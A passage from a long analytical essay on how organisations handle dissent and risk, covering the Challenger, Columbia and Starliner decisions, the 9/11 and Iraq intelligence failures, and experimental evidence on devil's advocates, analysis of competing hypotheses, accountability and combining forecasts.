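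The two accounts suggest different reforms. If bad managers were the problem, NASA could replace them or give engineers a veto. If Vaughan is right, new managers would inherit the same record of accepted damage and probably reach the same decision. Thiokol's own engineers had approved earlier flights despite damage to the O-ring seals, which supports her view. But her account can't be complete, because at least one of those engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had not come to see the damage as normal. Six months before the launch, he warned his managers in writing that the seals could cause deaths. Vaughan explains well why the engineers' case looked weak to people who had accepted seal damage for years, but pressure from an important customer better explains why Thiokol reversed its advice within half an hour.

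The engineers also didn't present their strongest evidence. They concentrated on the flights with damage, and one of the worst of those had been at 75°F, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. The Rogers Commission later counted all 24 previous flights. Three of the 20 at 66°F or above had damaged seals, compared with all four of those at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be

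$$\binom{7}{4} \bigg/ \binom{24}{4} = \frac{35}{10{,}626} \approx \frac{1}{300}.$$

The commission chose where to divide the flights after seeing the data, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks from this figure. Still, all the data was in files that both sides could open. A veto for the engineers would have saved the crew, but a rule requiring someone to plot every flight before the meeting might have saved them too.

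### What NASA changed, and what it changed back

NASA took 32 months to return the shuttle to flight after the Challenger disaster. *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's official report on the second shuttle disaster, traces what happened to the Rogers Commission's recommendations after the first.

| Recommendation in 1986 | What happened |
|---|---|
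| Change the booster joint | NASA redesigned it, and it never failed again |
| Review a structure in which project managers answered more to their own centres than to the shuttle programme | NASA moved control to its Washington headquarters, then moved it back to the Johnson Space Center in Texas in 1996 |
| Create a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency | NASA created the office but left each centre in charge of its own safety staff |
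| Fly only as often as resources allow | By 2003 the needs of the space station were driving the launch schedule |

NASA began to retreat from its reforms in 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, when it set out to cut the shuttle's costs by 3 to 5% a year. It did so partly because people thought it had overreacted to the Rogers Commission. The shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. Headquarters civil servants working on the shuttle fell from 120 to about a dozen.

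NASA made these changes despite clear warnings. In 1995 an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space programme, called the shuttle "mature and reliable" and recommended much less NASA oversight. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which independently reviews NASA's safety, replied that this view smacked of complacency. José Garcia, a senior engineer, wrote to President Clinton that NASA was about to abolish the system in which government and contractor teams checked each other's work. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle programme at headquarters, objected to moving control back to Johnson. Daniel Goldin, NASA's administrator, gave him several chances to argue his case but made the change anyway, and O'Connor resigned.

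O'Connor argued that the headquarters arrangement had worked for ten years without an accident. That was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the shuttle had flown only 49 times between its return to service and the change. If the risk of losing a shuttle was 2% on each flight, the chance of 49 safe flights in a row was 0.98⁴⁹, or 37%. But Goldin had no better evidence that NASA could do without the arrangement. A run of safe flights makes expensive precautions look unnecessary, whether or not the precautions prevented accidents.

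The board put much of the blame on NASA's culture, especially a belief dating from the moon landings that outsiders had little to teach the agency. This may well be true, but it is hard to test because almost any ignored warning could count as evidence for it. The cuts in money and staff are easier to document, but they don't show that a larger staff would have saved Columbia, because the outcome depended on what a few managers did during one flight.

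### The pictures nobody took

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day but couldn't tell whether it had done any damage. NASA staff and contractors made three separate requests for the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit.

Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, tried to find out who needed the pictures, found nobody with a formal requirement, and had the request to the military stopped. The engineers analysing the foam strike wanted the pictures, but their request had gone through a different line of management. One of them, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but didn't send it. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

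Secrecy also contributed. The board found that nobody in the mission's chain of command held the clearance needed to know what the military's cameras could do, so managers didn't know how much the pictures would show when they turned them down. They could have asked someone to find out, but the board found no sign that anyone did.

NASA had come to accept foam strikes in the same way as it had accepted O-ring damage. The design rules required that nothing hit the shuttle, but foam had fallen off on many flights and the shuttle had always come home, so managers treated the damage as something to repair after landing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that people throughout the organisation had accepted foam strikes without enough engineering justification, and that safety staff had stayed silent. Like Thiokol's engineers, the engineers on Columbia had to prove that there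 was a serious problem. They couldn't get pictures of the damage until they had shown that it was serious, and they needed the pictures to show that.

The board later found that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been risky but just feasible if NASA had understood the damage early enough. The pictures could therefore have been useful, even though Ham had said there wasn't much anyone could do about damage in orbit. If there was only a 2% chance that they would reveal a fatal hole, and a rescue would work half the time, taking them would save the crew on one in every 100 such flights, for very little effort. On those assumptions, refusing them was a bad decision however the flight ended.

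*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan wrote most of the chapter in the board's report that draws the comparison with Challenger, so the board's agreement with her theory isn't independent evidence for it.

After Columbia, NASA gave senior engineers and safety officials authority independent of the programme they were checking, and created a formal process for appealing disagreements. Crews began to inspect their shuttles in orbit. In 2006 O'Connor, back at NASA as its safety chief, and the agency's chief engineer recorded their objections to launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come off. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. They didn't appeal, because the crew could take shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely, which is very weak evidence that Griffin was right. Even so, the process was a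 great improvement on 1986, because the person deciding knew who disagreed with him and why.

### Starliner

NASA's next serious test was Starliner, a capsule Boeing built to carry astronauts to the space station. Its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, launched in June 2024. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and for a while it couldn't move forward. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. NASA then spent eleven weeks working out whether the crew could safely come home in it, and on 24 August decided to bring Starliner back empty.

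At the time, officials called this a lesson from the shuttle. Russ DeLoach, NASA's safety chief, said he had concentrated on "combating organizational silence", according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024). The final decision was unanimous. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, said the discussions had been tense but that nobody had yelled or screamed.

Investigators whom NASA appointed in February 2025 heard a different account in 66 interviews. NASA published their report, with redactions, a year later. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes how one person quoted in the report remembered yelling in meetings and another called it the ugliest environment they had worked in. Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026) quotes one person who told the investigators, "I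 stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed". Some felt that NASA had to show Starliner was unsafe, instead of Boeing having to show it was safe. The Rogers Commission had made the same complaint 38 years before the flight.

The interviews took place months later, and people who lost arguments may remember the meetings as worse than they were. But Stich had an obvious reason to play down the conflict in public. The interviewees' account is probably closer to the truth, since several of them brought up the bad behaviour without being asked.

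Michael Roberto, a management professor who had studied the Columbia accident, saw the same pattern in Starliner, with leaders discouraging people from talking openly about ambiguous risks. In the passage that troubled him most, the investigators reported that independent technical officials felt programme leaders undervalued or ignored them, and that somebody above the programme had to step in before it did more analysis (Roberto 2026, *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*).

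That passage can also be read as support for the reforms. Thiokol's engineers lost their argument in an evening, and the Columbia engineers never got the pictures they wanted. In 2024 the people with doubts got weeks of extra tests, and NASA chose the cautious option. The reforms after Columbia had created the posts held by the technical officials who pressed for the analysis. Objecting was still unpleasant and could still hurt a person's career, but the objections did reach NASA's leaders.

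Caution was also much easier in 2024. The astronauts were safe on the station, and SpaceX, NASA's other supplier, had a capsule that could bring them home, so even a low risk of a crash was a good reason to wait. The investigators noted that several managers had gained their experience on the shuttle, whose crews often had nowhere safe to wait, and may have assumed that they had to accept the risk of flying home. NASA had the second capsule because its policy was to have two suppliers. Isaacman (2026), in *Message from Jared Isaacman*, his letter to staff as NASA's administrator, blames that policy for influencing how people discussed the risks of flying Starliner.

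The reforms seem to have helped much less before the launch. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights. Isaacman writes that the investigations of those flights often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted an unexplained anomaly, which is very close to what Vaughan described. In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date, so there was rarely a good time to start a long investigation. The Spokesman-Review reported that members of the safety panel asked before the launch whether everyone knew who was responsible for managing risk, and NASA assured them that everyone did. Investigators later found overlapping roles and unclear authority. SpaceQ (2026) reports that NASA teams outside the programme felt excluded from information sharing, while the programme's own staff felt overwhelmed by outsiders'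 contributions.

Starliner's safe landing without its crew does not show that the doubters were wrong. Another thruster failed on the way down, leaving no backup for one of the capsule's movements. If the remaining thruster had failed too, anyone on board would have died.

NASA didn't at first classify the flight as a mishap, partly because of concern for Starliner's reputation, according to Isaacman. The programme began by investigating itself. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety panel, thought that declaring a mishap early would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide on the crew's return. In September 2026 NASA announced that it would fly Starliner without a crew in December or January, and with a crew by 2028. The investigators had made 61 recommendations, but NASA still wants two suppliers, so the pressure they described remains.

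### Two intelligence failures with opposite lessons

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 found something close to a hidden profile, with related facts scattered among officials and never put together. The CIA learned in January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had an American visa. In March it learned that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. It didn't have them put on a watchlist until late August 2001, and the FBI had only just begun to look for them when they helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. An FBI agent in Phoenix had also warned that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools, and agents in Minneapolis had arrested a suspicious student pilot.

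An FBI agent investigating an earlier al-Qaeda attack asked to join the search for Mihdhar, but colleagues told him that the rules separating criminal investigations from intelligence prevented it. The commission concluded that everyone involved had misunderstood those rules. It also found that officials risked punishment for sharing too much information but almost nothing for sharing too little. It recommended rewarding people for sharing and weakening the need-to-know rule.

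The commission admitted that the important facts were much easier to pick out afterwards, and it couldn't say that sharing them would have stopped the attacks. Finding Mihdhar and Hazmi would have removed two of the 19 hijackers, and might or might not have exposed the rest.

A year later, the agencies made almost the opposite mistake. Senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, a joint judgement by all the agencies. The agencies wrote it in about three weeks and issued it in October 2002. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion in 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no nuclear programme more recent than 1991.

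A central piece of evidence for an Iraqi nuclear programme was Iraq's attempt to buy thousands of strong aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department's centrifuge experts, the best in the government, thought the tubes were probably for ordinary rockets, but the department still believed, on other evidence, that Iraq was restarting its programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the experts about the tubes and was the only agency to say that the evidence for a nuclear programme wasn't compelling. A large majority of agencies therefore supported the conclusion, even though the government's best centrifuge experts rejected its most prominent evidence.

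The estimate printed both dissents, but few people seem to have read them. According to a later count by the *Washington Post*, no more than six senators read past the summary of the secret version before voting to authorise war. The public version falsely stated that all experts agreed Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. It mentioned that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these included the government's centrifuge experts.

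Better presentation might not have changed much. The White House hadn't asked for the estimate, and its policy on Iraq was well advanced by then. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure, argued that careful analysts with the same evidence should have been less certain but would still have thought that Iraq probably had weapons programmes. Even the State Department's intelligence bureau, which was right about the nuclear programme, didn't dissent on chemical and biological weapons.

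### Who doubted Curveball

The case that Iraq had biological weapons depended heavily on an Iraqi defector in Germany with the code name Curveball. He claimed to have worked on mobile laboratories for making germ weapons, and admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up. German intelligence wouldn't let American officers question him, but it interviewed him itself and sent reports to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which passed them on. Two inquiries, by the Senate's intelligence committee and a presidential commission, worked out who had doubted him.

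| Who had doubts | What they knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| British intelligence | Some of his behaviour was typical of a fabricator, though much of his story seemed credible | It told the CIA in 2002 |
| German intelligence | Nobody could confirm his story, and he seemed unstable | An officer warned the head of the CIA's European division that he might be a fabricator |
| A Defense Department official, the only American intelligence officer to have met him before the war | He had seemed hungover, and there were questions about who he was | The official objected on reading a draft of Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations |
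| The CIA's European division | What the Germans had said | It argued with the agency's weapons analysts, who continued to trust him |

Powell, the Secretary of State, used Curveball's story in his speech on 5 February 2003. The head of the CIA's European division said he had warned the agency's leaders beforehand, but they said they didn't remember being warned. A CIA official wrote back to the Defense Department's man that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or hadn't said.

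Sharing more information would have helped only up to a point. The weapons analysts heard some of the doubts in December 2002 and explained them away, much as participants in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiment did when they already preferred a candidate. The Senate committee called the failure "group think", but this wasn't quite what Janis meant by the term, because the people involved worked in different agencies and many had never met. A shared assumption that Iraq must have weapons explains the failure better than loyalty to a close group.

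### The reform of 2004 and the analytic standards

In December 2004, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. The act created a Director of National Intelligence to lead the agencies, a job the director of the CIA had previously done while also running the CIA. It also gave a legal basis to a National Counterterrorism Center, where analysts from different agencies could see one another's information. But the Pentagon kept control of several of the largest agencies, and the act required the new director to respect the departments' authority, so the director had much more power to coordinate the agencies than to command them.

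A 2007 directive then set rules for analysts, and the director's office revised it in 2015. Analysts must describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain any change from earlier judgements. The 2015 version defines terms for probability in numbers, so "likely" means a 55 to 80% chance. With such a rule, Kennedy could have learned that when his generals gave the Bay of Pigs invasion a "fair chance", they meant about 30%. The act also required agencies to use techniques for challenging their own conclusions.

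The first serious test of sharing went badly. In November 2009, a father warned the American embassy in Nigeria about the extremism of his son, a young Nigerian named Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab. Other reports suggested that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was planning to use a Nigerian. On 25 December, Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit and failed only because his bomb didn't work properly. Analysts at the new center had access to the reports but hadn't connected them. The reform had removed the barrier to sharing that existed in 2001, but nobody had enough time, or a clear enough duty, to follow up each lead.

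The evidence for the analytic standards is somewhat better, and they seem to have changed how analysts write about doubt. A 2007 estimate reversed the agencies' view of two years earlier and judged that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons work in 2003. That conclusion was unwelcome to the White House, and the estimate stated how confident the agencies were in each part of it. In 2021 the published summary on the origin of Covid-19 described how the agencies divided and how confident each side was, which the public paper on Iraq had not done.

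It is much less clear that analysts are right more often. American agencies correctly warned in 2022 that Russia would invade Ukraine, then wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. No public study appears to compare the accuracy of their judgements before and after 2007, and most of those judgements are still secret. Even compliance with the standards is hard to measure. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues had 15 people use them to grade 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual graders disagreed so much that their scores were unreliable. Averages across at least three graders were much more consistent, but the experiment didn't test whether higher-scoring reports were more accurate.

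The standards also give little protection to the people who follow them. In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which writes the joint estimates, judged that Venezuela's government probably wasn't directing a criminal gang, contradicting the Trump administration's claim. The next month Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the council's acting head and his deputy. Her office accused them of politicising intelligence, and critics said she had punished them for an unwelcome finding. The council had kept its judgement despite a request from her staff to rewrite it, but the dismissals could discourage other analysts from reporting unwelcome conclusions.

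### The price of wider sharing

After 2001 the State Department put many of its diplomatic cables on a secret network that the military also used. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of them, along with hundreds of thousands of military reports, and gave them to WikiLeaks. Manning's job required access to the network but not to most of the cables. The State Department then cut off the network's access to its database of cables, undoing part of the reform. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists a huge collection of documents on surveillance. In 2022 and 2023 Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old in the Air National Guard who maintained computer systems, posted secret reports on the war in Ukraine to an online chat group.

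By common estimates, at least half a million people had access to the network Manning used. If each had a one in a million chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 39%. More careful vetting can't do much to reduce a risk that is already so small for each person. Limiting how much one person can copy would do more. It would also have been compatible with most of what the 9/11 Commission wanted, because an analyst hunting for al-Qaeda needed to know that Mihdhar had a visa but didn't need to copy a quarter of a million cables.

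Nobody can say with any confidence whether the sharing was worth these leaks. Officials claimed the leaks did serious damage, much of which they couldn't describe in public, and any attacks that sharing prevented may be secret too. Snowden's documents also started a public debate that led Congress to restrict one surveillance programme in 2015, so not everyone would see that leak as purely harmful.

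### Judging a reform by the next disaster

"It didn't get fixed last time," Steven Wallace, a member of the Columbia board, said in 2003, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*. That is a natural conclusion to draw from a second accident, but the shuttle's record doesn't support it as clearly as one might think. NASA lost a shuttle on the 25th flight and then flew 87 times before losing another. Compare two possibilities: either the risk was always 2% per flight, or the reforms after Challenger cut it from 4% to 1%. The chances of getting exactly this record are

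$$0.02^2 \times 0.98^{111} \approx 0.000042 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.04 \times 0.96^{24} \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{87} \approx 0.000063.$$

A reform can prevent most accidents and still be followed by one. Even after Columbia, someone who started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should be about 60% confident that the reforms cut the risk by three-quarters. Other starting figures would give other answers, and the calculation can't separate the effect of new procedures from that of the new booster joint.

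By 2003 some of the reforms were also no longer in force. NASA had stopped running the shuttle from headquarters seven years before Columbia was lost, so the accident is less useful as evidence against that arrangement than as evidence that one administrator could undo it too easily. The redesigned booster joint lasted because nobody had a reason to change it back. Congress would have to pass a law to abolish the post of Director of National Intelligence, but the director, Tulsi Gabbard, could announce in 2025 that she would cut her office's staff by more than 40%. Most process reforms consist of changes to staff numbers and reporting lines, which are easy to reverse.

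NASA and the intelligence agencies are also a biased sample, because they are famous partly for failing more than once. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the US Navy started a safety programme called SUBSAFE. Before the Navy certifies a submarine, builders must document proof that the parts keeping the sea out are sound, and inspectors from outside the project check that proof. The Navy has lost one submarine since then, the Scorpion in 1968, which had not been through the full programme. The Columbia board studied SUBSAFE as a model for NASA. The Navy requires the people who want to dive to prove that the submarine is safe, and Thiokol's engineers needed NASA to put the same burden on the people who wanted to launch in 1986.

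## Do red teams, devil's advocates and similar remedies work when tested?

Researchers can't isolate the effect of one change in procedure from an organisation's history, because too much else changes at the same time. But some remedies are simple enough to test by trying them on a randomly chosen half of a group and comparing the two halves. Psychologists have tested devil's advocates, accountability and a popular technique for intelligence analysts this way. Nobody has run such an experiment with a president's advisers or a commando raid, so the evidence on those still comes from individual cases.

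### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A *devil's advocate* is someone a group assigns to argue against the plan it favours, whatever that person's own view. In theory, the advocate will raise weaknesses that nobody else would mention, and nobody will resent the criticism because making it is the advocate's job.

In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of the experiments done up to then. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. The experiments usually compared them with people who received one expert's recommendation and no criticism of it, so the result mainly shows that some criticism is better than none.

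*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies of devil's advocates and *dialectical inquiry*, in which a group debates its plan against a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. The experiments, mostly with students, favoured devil's advocates, while the case and field studies, mostly with practising managers, supported dialectical inquiry. Leaders took part in the field studies but not in the experiments, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the technique.

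Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether a critic who is playing a part works as well as one who means it. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the experiment. Each participant considered a compensation claim and exchanged arguments with three other people, whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the three always agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. The third either agreed too, argued for a high award because he believed in it, or made the same arguments for a high award because he had been asked to play devil's advocate.

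Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for the view they already held, whereas a sincere dissenter led people to think about both sides. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explained that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. In another experiment, her team counted the solutions people proposed to a problem and rated their quality. People who faced a sincere dissenter again did better, even when those in the other condition knew that the devil's advocate privately believed what he was arguing.

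Neither experiment measured whether people reached the right decision, and a longer list of thoughts isn't necessarily a better one. But Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found the same difference in how groups look for information. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three, and real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to reduce the groups' bias towards information that supported their favourite option. This fits what Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found about disagreement in groups with hidden profiles. The two remedies may also work together. In an experiment on repeated investments, groups were less inclined to persist with a losing option if their members had disagreed at the start and one of them also played devil's advocate.

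George Ball, President Johnson's Under Secretary of State, sincerely argued against escalating the Vietnam War, but Johnson escalated it anyway. Ball recalled in his memoirs that Johnson called him the devil's advocate so that outsiders who heard about his objections wouldn't think the government was divided.

A minister who wants good criticism should therefore look for somebody who already disagrees, and appoint a devil's advocate only if she can't find such a person. She may well not find one in a secret programme, because the people who control access can choose to admit only its supporters. Real disagreement can also cause harm, such as feuds, that an afternoon's experiment won't detect. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), which combines 78 articles on disagreements about company strategy, notes that four decades of research had produced no consistent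 findings.

### Multiple advocacy

The political scientist Alexander George proposed in 1972 that presidents should organise disagreement instead of appointing someone to simulate it. In his system, *multiple advocacy*, officials who favour different policies argue for them in front of the president, who then chooses. A *custodian*, normally the national security adviser, keeps the debate fair, strengthens the weaker side, brings in new advisers if nobody is defending a serious option, and arranges independent checks of important assumptions.

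George set three conditions. The advocates must be roughly equal in competence, information, staff and influence. The president or his close aides must take part and monitor the process. There must also be enough time for a real debate. He warned that the system can fail unnoticed, for example when advisers settle their differences in private and bring the president a unanimous recommendation.

Compartmentalisation violates the first condition by design, because an advocate who can't see the secret information can't argue on equal terms. The State Department's Cuba specialists were in this position before the Bay of Pigs. The custodian could get such people access, but he may not want to if he supports the plan.

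Jimmy Carter had strong rival advisers in Cyrus Vance, his Secretary of State, and Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser. Vance opposed a mission to rescue American hostages in Iran, but he was on holiday when Carter approved it on 11 April 1980, and the deputy who sat in for him knew little about it. Carter gave Vance a hearing four days after the decision, but Vance changed nobody's mind and resigned. Brzezinski, who should have overseen the debate neutrally, was one of the mission's main supporters.

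George based his proposal on historical cases, and it would be very hard to test in any other way. Jost found that governments with well-connected departments start fewer failed crises, which gives the proposal some indirect support. But its conditions are so demanding that a supporter can blame almost any failure on an unmet condition.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, or ACH, to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that fits. It is probably the best known of the *structured analytic techniques*, step-by-step methods that American, British and other agencies adopted widely after the intelligence failures of 2001 and 2002. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer called it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". It has eight steps:

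1. List every possible explanation.
2. List the evidence that bears on them.
3. Draw a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, and score each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove any evidence that doesn't help to distinguish between the explanations.
5. Add up only the negative scores. The explanation with the smallest total is the most likely.
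6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few important pieces of evidence meant something else.
7. Report the conclusion.
8. List future events that would support or undermine it.

The fifth step of ACH is strange because it ignores all the evidence in favour of an explanation. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five pieces of evidence. One explanation scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and the other scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The second wins because only the negative scores count, although there is hardly any evidence for it. An explanation can therefore do well in ACH because nobody has looked into it much.

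Mandel and his colleagues tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half of the analysts, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then used it, while the others worked however they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and had 12 clues, such as how many members of each tribe spoke a certain language.

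Treating the clues as independent gives a 46% probability that he is a Conda, which makes Conda the right answer. The clues alone slightly favour the Acanda tribe, at 36% against 33% for Conda. But only 5% of the population are Acanda, compared with 30% who are Conda. The right answer therefore depends on the sizes of the tribes, and ACH has no step for taking them into account.

Mandel and his colleagues analysed the answers. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines the notes the analysts made while working.

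| | Analysts using ACH | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Took the sizes of the tribes into account | 12% | 52% |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Average sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between their ratings of the clues' usefulness and actual usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) helped analysts see which clues were useful, but it didn't make their conclusions more accurate. Someone who ignored all the information and gave each tribe a 25% chance would have had an average error of 0.135, much lower than that of the analysts who used ACH or those who didn't.

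The difference in average error between the groups could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from ACH reducing the error by 0.02 to ACH increasing it by 0.11, so a worthwhile benefit on this task is unlikely. Only five of the 25 analysts in the ACH group followed the rule of counting just the negative scores, so the result may not show how well ACH works when it is followed. But these analysts had just taken the course and had the instructions in front of them, and analysts with a deadline are unlikely to follow the rule more closely. Those who broke it also used more of the evidence.

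A better objection is that the task supplied all four explanations, so the experiment couldn't test whether ACH helps when analysts have overlooked the right one. ACH may be most useful in that situation. Before the Iraq war, for example, few analysts seriously considered that Saddam Hussein had got rid of his weapons and was hiding the fact. The analysts in the experiment also had only 14 months' experience on average.

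However, other experiments also found no benefit from analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave people evidence of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work, and ACH still brought no advantage. Law students who had learned the method judged a suspect's guilt no differently from students who hadn't, and only about a third of them used its table. *Teaching Structured Analytic Techniques across Nations* (2025) points out that agencies teach these techniques in different ways, so the results may not apply equally everywhere.

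American intelligence agencies could have settled much of this themselves, but a RAND study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that the agencies don't systematically check whether the techniques work. In a small sample of intelligence reports, the study found that the minority using the techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes. This is the intended effect, but the techniques may not have caused it, since analysts may choose them when they already have more time or a more open mind.

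### Having to justify a decision

People think differently when they expect to justify themselves, though not always better. In 1983 Philip Tetlock asked people to judge a murder case. Those who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to the evidence they read first. People who knew before reading that they would have to justify it didn't make this mistake. Telling people only after they had read the evidence made no difference, since they had already formed an impression.

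In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed research on accountability and found that it makes people more self-critical only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn, before they make up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. They must also believe that the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a right to ask. People who know the audience's opinion tend to adopt it, and people who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending what they did. Accountability can even make some judgements worse, because people anxious to justify themselves may give weight to irrelevant details.

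The review also found that people usually reason better when they have to defend their method than when they have to answer for the result. Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues qualified this in 2017 with an experiment on more than a thousand forecasters over ten months. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their method, and both groups did better than those who answered for neither. But the forecasters in this experiment made many forecasts and soon learned the results. A minister who approves one rocket flight learns very little from the result, so it makes more sense to ask her how she decided.

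Officials in secret programmes rarely meet the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock describe. They usually answer to one superior, whose opinion they know. A leader can partly fix this simply by keeping her opinion to herself until she has heard from everyone. She could also tell officials at the start that a cleared reviewer from another department will question them. A reviewer who hasn't taken a side would be better, but is hard to find when only a few people know about the programme.

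### Combining separate estimates

A leader can also ask her advisers for separate probabilities and combine them mathematically. In the experiment on ACH, Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, which cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. They then averaged the adjusted probabilities of all 50 analysts, which cut the error to 0.09, 61% below the original figure. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three analysts.

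Some of that improvement doesn't depend on what the analysts knew. Averaging also reduced the error of randomly generated answers, because they average out at about 25% for each tribe. But averaging did bring out some real knowledge, since it helped put the tribes in the right order, which it didn't do for random answers, and the error of 0.09 is lower than the 0.135 one gets by knowing nothing.

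The main evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran between 2011 and 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of questions about world politics, such as whether a leader would lose power by a certain date. The organisers scored each forecast with the *Brier score*, which in its simplest form is $(p - o)^2$, where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

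*Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' scores by 6 to 11% compared with an untrained group, and did so consistently over four years. The gain is modest, but very few remedies in this field have such strong evidence behind them.

Combining forecasts also helps, for a simple reason. For *n* forecasts with an average of $\bar{p}$,

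$$(\bar{p} - o)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - \bar{p})^2.$$

When forecasts are scored by squared error, where lower is better, the score of the average forecast equals the forecasters' average score minus a measure of how much they disagree. The average forecast therefore never scores worse than the forecasters do on average, and its advantage grows with their disagreement. If three people say 40%, 60% and 80% and the event happens, their scores average 0.187, while their average forecast of 60% scores 0.16.

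The tournament's winning team, the Good Judgment Project, also pushed its averages towards 0 or 100%. To see why, suppose that three officials give an event a 50% chance, then each see a different, independent piece of evidence and move to 70%. Their average is 70%. But each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so somebody who had seen all three would put the odds at (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of about 93%. Compartmentalisation can divide evidence between officials in this way, and a plain average of their estimates then understates the strength of the government's combined evidence.

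The same adjustment would be a mistake with a hidden profile, where the advisers' estimates all rest on the same few facts. So a leader needs to know whether her advisers' reasons overlap before she can combine their estimates properly. In a secret programme, she may need one trusted person with access to every file to check for overlap.

In one comparison, the project's best combined forecasts were about 35% more accurate than those of a prediction market for intelligence analysts with access to secret information. The two groups also combined their forecasts differently, so this gap doesn't measure how much the secret information helped.

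The tournaments used only questions that would have a clear answer fairly soon. Popular Science's *Can Intelligence Analysts Predict The Future?* reports one study's conclusion that prediction is a skill but needs a special environment to develop. Decisions on dangerous technology are a poor environment for developing that skill, because the events are rare and the answers come late or never. If a forecaster gives a certain kind of accident a 1% chance, it would take around 1,000 such forecasts to tell reliably whether the real chance is 2%.

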